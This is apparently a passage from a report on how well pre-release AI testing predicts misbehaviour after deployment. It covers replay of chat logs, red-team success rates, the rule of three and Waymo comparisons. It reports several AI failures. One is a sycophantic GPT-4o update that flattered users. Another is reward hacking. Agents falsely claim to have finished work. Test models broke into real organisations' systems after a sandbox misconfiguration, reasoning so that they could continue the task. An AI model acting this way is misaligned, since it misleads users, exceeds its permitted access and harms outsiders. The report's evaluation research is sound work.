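Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay those in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People agreed to publish them in return for free use of older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior in the replies with the rates in actual use. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations.

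That is a modest loss, given that the conversations were about two years old. But WildChat was a poor guide to which of two models would do better. Predictions based on it were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. They needed a range of about 11-fold in either direction to cover 95% of the forecasts, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would be compatible with anything from about 1 to 110. That range could help an outsider tell common failures from rare ones, but it is far too wide to check most pass marks. Tests on WildChat did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as in actual use, although the older models in the original conversations had not behaved that way. These tests also ranked models from several companies in nearly the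 same order as Petri, an automated tool that probes for dangerous behaviour.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader that sees only a confident answer has little way to detect the model's uncertainty.

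WildChat is weakest on behaviour associated with agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and few resemble long tasks. For six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 in the same analysis. A few rates close to zero may have inflated it, since dividing by a tiny rate gives a very large ratio. Forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for chance in small counts.

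### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is harder for agents because each step depends on what the tools return. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. The developer often can't restore every file and service to its earlier state. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

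OpenAI tried using a second language model to simulate the tools on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. The second model could consult the original record of the task, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services.

To judge how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another model two versions of the end of a task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra materials and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might notice differences that it missed.

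A simulation that looks real may still give the wrong rates, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself. The rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in actual use, within the margin of error. This was a favourable case, because a model repeating its own tasks will often take similar steps, which lets the simulator reuse the original tool responses. The original record is less helpful when a new model takes different steps, which is when a developer most needs a good forecast. GPT-5.5, simulated in the same way before its release, misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

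### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI has continued to make such forecasts. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the company's internal use of Codex. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in that simulation, over more than 54,000 tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

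A system card is published at release, so it can include a forecast but not the outcome. Readers could check the Astra forecast only if OpenAI later published the same measurement from real tasks, as it did for GPT-5.4. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added to the card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI produced all the comparisons of forecasts with outcomes described here, and it also built the models, the replay software and the graders. Its researchers reported results that counted against their method, which makes the study more credible, but an independent test would still be valuable. Outsiders can't run the full test because they have neither recent conversations to replay nor real replies to check the forecasts against. In related work, UK AISI ran tasks from its staff's use of a coding agent through a test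 environment and tested whether models could distinguish the results from real use. That measures how realistic a test is but doesn't forecast how often a model will misbehave. Another chatbot company could repeat the whole procedure on its own users' conversations, which would also show whether the method works for models other than OpenAI's.

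## Do red-team findings predict incidents?

Few of the conversations a developer can replay come from people trying to cause harm. To learn what such people could do, developers use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. An incident rate is the number of harmful events per unit of real use, so it also depends on how many people try and what happens after they succeed. Nobody appears to have published a study that compares the two rates for the same AI system. The closest study, by Williams and colleagues, found that results on difficult prompts were poor predictors of misbehaviour in use, but it counted bad replies rather than harm.

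The two rates are linked by a simple product:

expected incidents = amount of use × share of users who try × chance that a try succeeds × chance that nothing else stops the harm

Suppose people have 500 million conversations with a chatbot and one in 100,000 involves an attacker, which makes 5,000 attackers. If each tries once and the red team's success rate of 5% applies to them, 250 succeed. If each makes 20 independent tries at the same 5% rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and about 3,200 succeed. If account bans or the attackers' lack of skill or materials then stop 99 of every 100 who succeed, those 3,200 successes lead to 32 incidents.

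Improvements also help less against persistent attackers. If the developer halves the success rate per attempt to 2.5%, attackers who try once succeed half as often, but the number who succeed at least once in 20 tries falls by only 38%, to about 2,000.

### What a success rate measures

Tries are rarely independent. If the 5% means that one request in 20 always works and the others never do, repeating a request doesn't help and the number of successful attackers stays at 250. Real models fall between these extremes. Chu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, an older open model, complied with 31% of 160 supposedly harmful requests on the first try. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent it each request 50 times, using a setting that makes replies more varied, and got at least one success for 83% of them. If every request had a 31% chance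 of success on each try, nearly all would have succeeded at least once, so some requests must have been much less likely to work than others.

An attack's success rate means little without the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new attack was tried 392 times on each request and the established one only once. With 392 independent tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

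Errors by the grader, usually another AI model, can distort the rate further:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If 1% of attacks succeed, and the grader catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures, the measured success rate is 5.9%, nearly six times the true one. Graders can also be stricter with one system than another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but their measured rates are 60% and 46%.

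Some successful red-team attacks would harm nobody. For example, one of the 160 requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that a chatbot would clearly break OpenAI's policy by complying in only one of the ten requests about political activity.

### How many people try?

Many users try to get round a chatbot's refusals, but few seem to be criminals. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. About a quarter said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused to. They were about equally likely to do it for fun, to test the chatbot's limits or to get particular information. One respondent wanted a gory scene for a book. Grosse and Ebert asked whether people had ever tried, so the results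 don't show what share of conversations contain an attempt, and they provide little evidence about the much smaller group who intend serious harm.

Researchers can use conversation logs to estimate what share of conversations contain a problem, but only if a program can detect it. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, searched 2.2 million conversations, mostly from public collections of 2023 and 2024. About 5% contained a toxic message from the user, and in a third of those the chatbot's reply was also toxic. The program scored messages for toxic language, so an insult could count as an attack while a polite request for a poison recipe might not.

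The WildChat logs support treating attempts and successes as separate factors. Users' messages stayed about equally toxic over time, but the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023, which Creo and colleagues attribute to updated models.

Nobody outside the AI companies has a large collection of real attacks to check a red team's methods against. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference is partly by design, since most real queries are harmless, and the test requests may be closer to what attackers write. But without evidence of that resemblance, a model that refuses every test request could still comply with every real attack, so, as Kaur points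 out, a clean test result puts no upper limit on harm in use.

### What misuse reports count

AI companies see the attacks on their own systems, but most of what they publish is about enforcement. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Earlier editions of the page gave half-year totals of 1.1 million (February 2025 edition), 690,000 (August 2025) and 1.45 million (January 2026).

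The latest figure is almost eight times the previous one, but misuse may have grown much less than that. Anthropic may have gained users or become better at detecting violations. In 2025 the page mentioned only the usage policy as grounds for a ban, but it now also includes the terms of service and the rules on which countries may use the product. The page doesn't give the total number of accounts, so readers can't calculate a ban rate. Some bans were also mistakes, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them after 398,000 appeals.

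Case reports describe the harm better but are no easier to turn into a rate. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of malicious users between February 2024 and October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The number a company finds depends partly on who is looking. For example, the investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. A count of networks is also a poor guide to the number of victims. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that two people whom Anthropic described as students attacked about fifty organisations.

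It is often unclear how much harm to attribute to one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models in one operation. OpenAI found in its 2025 report that malicious users mostly used AI to speed up old methods, so some of the harm would probably have happened without it.

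The number of reports from bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, depends on the reward and on how many people are looking. A report proves that an attack works, but not that anyone has used it to do harm. Public incident databases rely heavily on news coverage, so they over-represent striking events at well-known companies and miss harm that the victims never trace to an AI system. Neither source records how much people used the system. Lin and colleagues found the same gap in crash reports for self-driving cars.

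### The GPT-4o update

A fault in a model's ordinary behaviour can harm people without any attacker, so everyone who uses the model is exposed. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million.

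According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated tests generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But no release test measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' doubts and released the update.

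The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The problem was clear by April 27, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On April 28 it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial missed the problem even though it took place in the field. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in such trials. For this update it had also begun to use them as a reward in training, so the trial measured the same kind of approval that the model had been partly trained to win.

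OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking a release on these grounds even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trial looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first, and to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

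The case is a good reason to take testers' misgivings seriously, but it came to attention because the release went wrong. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble. Without that number, nobody can tell how reliably such doubts predict problems.

### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026, some security tests caused incidents themselves when models from several companies entered real organisations' systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a case involving a Meta model. Michael Parekh's *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026) describes one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

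Anthropic has published the most detail. On July 30, it reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found a fourth in August. In all four, testers had told a model to break into a practice target and said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so the model could reach real targets. The models also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products. The test conditions therefore caused the harm. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

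*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both in earlier tests. Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation, and Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running programs for users' login details. But no pre-release audit had included a security exercise that gave mixed evidence about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

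One test result might have served as a warning. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, and only one had been through certain exercises that teach a model to respect limits. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model's behaviour worse.

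After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation and measured how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system:

| Model | Severely harmful in the simulation | Test runs in the real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | None known |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | None known |
| Opus 5 | 31% | None known |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | None known |
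| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 1 (an early version) |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | None known |

A seventh run involved an internal research model. Mythos 5 has by far the highest rate, but Opus 4.7, which accounts for more than half of the runs, is near the bottom. The models may not have encountered the faulty set-up equally often, so the table doesn't show how well the simulation ranks them. Anthropic also designed the simulation with the incidents in mind, so it isn't a forecast.

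The simulation also shows that a red-team success rate can be far higher than an incident rate. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%, while Mythos 5 acted harmfully in 82% of simulated runs. The two figures cover different sets of models, but most of the difference probably comes from the conditions. In the simulation, the model always faced an impossible task and an automated tester that was trying to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. The models also acted harmfully only when they thought at least part of the situation was fake, which was true in the simulation.

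There have been few incidents, and luck affects how serious each one becomes. The internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, it stopped in only about 5% of the replays.

Incidents can also go unnoticed for months. The fourth, a break-in during a test of an early version of Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, but nobody knew about it until August. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the released model posed very little risk of catastrophic sabotage, but said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed with no major incident. That was a reasonable use of field evidence, and the break-in had not happened in public use. But a few weeks without a known major incident may partly reflect incidents that nobody has noticed yet. Anthropic later searched about 481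 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Parekh cites a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, many of them not yet public.

### Do artificial audits and ordinary conversations agree?

Incident counts are too poor to check a red team's ranking of models, so researchers have compared that ranking with one from ordinary conversations. The automated auditing tool Petri generates long scenarios meant to bring out dangerous behaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. Sheahan and Carroll instead gave 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of faults to look for.

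Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and agreed on 53 of the 55 possible pairs. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations:

- Ordinary conversations reveal a general level of safety that carries over to dangerous situations. If so, a cheap test on everyday prompts could show which models are most likely to fail when the stakes are high.
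- Petri's overall score depends largely on common faults, such as made-up facts or complying too readily. In that case both tests measure everyday quality, and their agreement says little about rare, dangerous failures.

They don't know which explanation is right. Ranking the models on only Petri's most dangerous scenarios would help decide, because the agreement should weaken if the second explanation is right.

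In this comparison, Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates. The judge was made by OpenAI, so its scores might be biased towards OpenAI's models. A different judge produced nearly the same order, but OpenAI made that one too. Neither ranking counts incidents, so even a perfect match would show only that the two tests agree.

### Failures that leave no incident

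Red-teaming can be valuable even if its success rates don't predict incidents. Chouldechova and colleagues note that many red teams aim for an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure is possible. One example can be enough for a developer to fix the fault, and incident counts then won't include the failures the fix prevented.

Successful fixes make it hard to judge red-teaming by later incidents. Suppose two chatbots each have 50 weaknesses, and their developers fix everything their red teams find. If one team finds 40 and the other finds 10, the first chatbot has 10 weaknesses left and the second has 40, so the chatbot with more findings will probably have fewer incidents. Now suppose both teams find 80% of the weaknesses, but one chatbot starts with 50 and the other with 10. The first team finds 40 and leaves 10, and the second finds eight and leaves two, so the chatbot with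 more findings will probably have more incidents. The number of findings helps predict incidents only if we also know how thoroughly each team searched and what the developer fixed.

A developer could estimate what a fix prevented by searching past conversations for the same attack. If the attack had already succeeded 300 times in a month, the fix probably prevented several thousand successes a year. The developer could also use the search to calculate the attack's success rate among real users and compare it with the red team's figure for the same model. This method would give no estimate for an attack that only the red team had thought of.

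## How much testing does it take to bound a rare failure?

If a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 100,000 test conversations produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, which is 300 failures a day for a chatbot that has 10 million conversations a day.

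The rule follows from the chance of a clean run. If each test fails with probability p, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p = 3/n. This limit rises to 4.7/n if the test finds one failure and 6.3/n if it finds two. For 99% confidence, the limit with no failures is 4.6/n.

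A developer can calculate how much the limit rises if the trials are not independent or the grader misses failures. If the 100,000 conversations are really 1,000 requests with 100 rewordings each, and all rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, the test counts as only 1,000 trials and the limit is 3 per 1,000. If the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles. The rule's assumption that the tests resemble real use is more dangerous, because no formula corrects for a mismatch. A failure that occurs only in long conversations could be common in use and never appear in a test made up of short ones.

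### Cars and aircraft

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they took a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the standard to meet. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars meet that standard takes about 275 million miles without a death (3 / 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

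Even safe cars would often fail this test. A car as safe as a human driver would be involved in three deaths on average over that distance, and would have a 5% chance of passing. A car twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74% of the time.

Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than putting an upper limit on it. An estimate with a margin of error of 20% needs about 96 deaths, because the margin is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and that test-driving alone can't show that a car is safe before release.

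The calculation also assumes that the car and its use stay the same throughout. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, made this point in a message quoted in Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). A software update weakens the evidence from all earlier miles, because the new version may fail in ways the old one didn't.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the reliability critical software needs is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. Engineers of life-critical systems have traditionally asked for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating one in a billion requires three billion missions without a failure. If each mission lasted an hour, a single test rig would take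 about 340,000 years to run them.

Past success is a weaker guide to the future than people tend to assume. If an engineer considers all failure rates equally plausible before testing, then after a time t without failure, the chance of getting through a further time s is t / (t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of surviving another year. Running several independently written programs side by side doesn't avoid the problem, because showing that they almost never fail together takes just as much testing.

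### Getting more from each test

Developers can escape these numbers only by adding information that a clean run lacks, and each way of adding it brings an assumption.

One option is to test risky cases more often than they occur in use, then reweight the results. Suppose one in 1,000 of a chatbot's conversations is about medicine doses, and it gives a dangerous answer in one in 2,000 of those. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 100 on doses and would probably contain no failures. If the developer instead tests 50,000 conversations about doses, it should find about 25 failures. It then multiplies the failure rate by the share of such conversations in use:

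0.001 × 25 / 50,000 = 0.5 failures per million conversations

This is a fairly precise estimate of a very low rate, but it covers only the danger the developer thought of. If another 50,000 tests on all other subjects find no failures, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 60 failures per million for those subjects, 120 times the estimate for doses. Oversampling gives a low limit for the whole system only if the developer knows where the failures are and has an accurate figure for how common the risky cases are.

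Simulation lets a developer test more cases than it could on the road. *TeraSim* (2025) ran Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, through about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic and estimated 4.2 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. A rate that high is easy to measure, but a program that matched the human rate used for comparison would crash only once in about 540,000 simulated miles. The simulator also gave the program the exact position of every surrounding object, so the test could not reveal crashes caused by failing to detect something.

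Evidence from before the test, such as a design review, can also strengthen the result. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain important because some uncertainty about reliability is unavoidable. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails once in 100,000 uses, and gives a 1% chance to a design flaw that makes it fail once in 100. A flawed system would pass 1,000 tests without a failure only about once in 23,000 attempts, so 1,000 clean tests almost rule out the flaw. The expert can then claim a failure rate of about one in 100,000, whereas the tests alone support only three in 1,000.

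Nearly all of that extra strength comes from the expert's judgment. The tests ruled out the flaw the expert had in mind, but 1,000 tests are too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in 100,000 from ten in 100,000. If the expert can't say how bad a flawed system would be, the cautious assumption is that it fails every time. An expert who is 99% confident can then claim, before any testing, only a failure rate of about one in 100.

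### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A chatbot test with no failures contains more information than the rule of three uses. One refused request might succeed once in 10,000 tries and another once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They measured it for a small sample of requests and used the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

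The method relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

and estimate the constants C and c from the ten riskiest requests in the sample. In other words, if Q(n) is written as 10 to the power −k, then k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a sample of 1,000 requests and the others are forecasts:

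| Number of requests | k | Chance that the riskiest one works on a single try |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 100,000 | 2.6 | 1 in 360 |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures and would have no sign that a much riskier request was likely to appear after release.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the chance that a request would produce one particular harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest chance for any single request in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they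 used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, but most of the probabilities were so small that this made little practical difference, and the average absolute error was under two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample instead of using only the top ten.

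A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer needs. The researchers sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would elicit such instructions on more than half of tries.

In all these experiments, the small and large samples came from the same pool of computer-generated requests. Real attackers change their requests when one fails, which Jones and colleagues did not test. The largest forecast covered at most about 1,000 times as many requests as the sample, well short of the billions that a popular chatbot receives. The method therefore helps when a sample is too small, but not when it differs from real use. Using recent real conversations, as in the replay method described earlier, would help make the sample more like real use.

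### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires, so its record shows what a very large amount of measured use can establish. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria that the company reviews before it approves new software. Four of them matter most here:

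- Collision avoidance. Waymo tests the software in conflicts that other road users cause and compares it with a model of an alert, unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger.
- Predicted collisions. Waymo forecasts crashes per million miles at each level of severity from real and simulated crashes and near misses, then compares the forecast with a human rate.
- Traffic rules. The software must reach a minimum score on groups of scenarios, and Waymo checks the most important rules against a target rate of violations per mile or successes per encounter.
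- Impeded progress. Waymo sets limits on improper stops and on delays to other vehicles.

The others include cybersecurity, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and the risk of severe injury. Favarò and colleagues write that no single method covers every danger and that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one number, so reviewers have to weigh the results together. Waymo (2025) notes that the industry has not agreed on how to make this decision.

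*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring after release as a check on the metrics used for approval. But the paper omits the pass marks and gives no forecast crash rates for particular releases. Without those forecasts, outsiders can see from the public record how safe the cars have been, but not how accurately Waymo predicted their safety.

### The crash record

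Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
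| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals include only chance variation in Waymo's crashes and assume the human crash rate is known exactly. Chance can't explain the difference, so the main doubt is whether the human rate is a fair comparison.

Waymo derives that rate from police records for the same areas and types of road, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally that drivers don't report. The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, but using a stricter group made little difference in one study by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*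 (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles.

The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American motor insurers. Researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

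Results for individual cities agreed less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting towards the busiest districts probably raises the human crash rate it uses for comparison. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this is based on about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would average only about two crashes over that distance.

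The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. That could lower Waymo's injury rate without its driving being any safer, but it can't explain the 93% reduction Waymo reports in crashes that injured pedestrians.

The record still does not directly show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock's calculation required 275 million miles without a death, but Waymo's main table combines deaths with serious injuries. Three such crashes are compatible with a rate of up to 2.9 per 100 million miles, which is above Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 1.09 deaths. The case for fewer deaths depends on the reasonable assumption that deaths fall when serious injuries do.

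### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while the bus was still loading or unloading. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, attributes this to a software release dated August 20 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it off.

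Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, about a week after the release went into wide use. Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo installed a fix on all its cars between November 5 and 17. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on December 10. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do.

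The incidents continued, and on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past, according to a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus too. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

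The fix could have lowered the rate of incidents per bus even though most of the counted incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, whereas the period after the fix includes most of a school year. The Austin case also had a different immediate cause, a human mistake. But the public can't calculate the rate because the total number of incidents is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The article also reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March.

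### Why the good average did not reveal the fault

A fault can be frequent enough to alarm a school district and still have no visible effect on the crash rate. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, meets a stopped school bus every 20,000 miles and wrongly passes one in ten. It would commit ten violations a week. If one violation in 10,000 injures a child, the fault would cause one injury crash every 19 years on average. At Waymo's overall rate, the same fleet would have about 70 injury crashes a year from all causes.

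Waymo's total also combines many versions of the software. The versions with the school-bus fault drove roughly 16 million miles, based on NHTSA's October 2025 figure of two million miles a week. Even with no deaths in those miles, the death rate could be as high as 17 times the human rate under the rule of three. Most of the evidence that a new release is safe must therefore come from its resemblance to earlier releases and from tests of particular situations.

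For the school-bus rule, such a test need not be large. Three thousand simulated encounters without a violation would bound the failure rate at one in 1,000, but only if they included the conditions in which the software classifies a waiting car as blocking the bus. The old features caused no known trouble until the new prediction method changed their effect, so each part could have passed tests on its own. Waymo's criteria also cover both obeying traffic rules and not delaying others, and the fault arose where these goals conflicted.

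Waymo has since recalled its software for other faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that slowed for a flooded lane on faster roads but might not stop. Another recall covers cars that could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA records that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so its 271.3 million miles provide no evidence about how often the construction-zone fault would cause a crash.

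## Who sets pass marks today, and do they allow for the gap?

Developers set most of their own pass marks, and laws and codes mainly govern the process. Of the main regimes, only the EU's code for the most advanced models explicitly calls for a margin that reflects how accurate earlier assessments were.

| Regime | Who fixes the pass mark? | Before testing? | Margin for error? | Field results checked against it? |
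|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider | Yes | Not required | The provider must check that the system still complies |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Before release, but not always before testing | Required, with no set size | Monitoring must help show whether the risk is still acceptable |
| US Food and Drug Administration | The maker, subject to FDA review | Yes, in trials with a performance goal | No general rule | Only for some devices |
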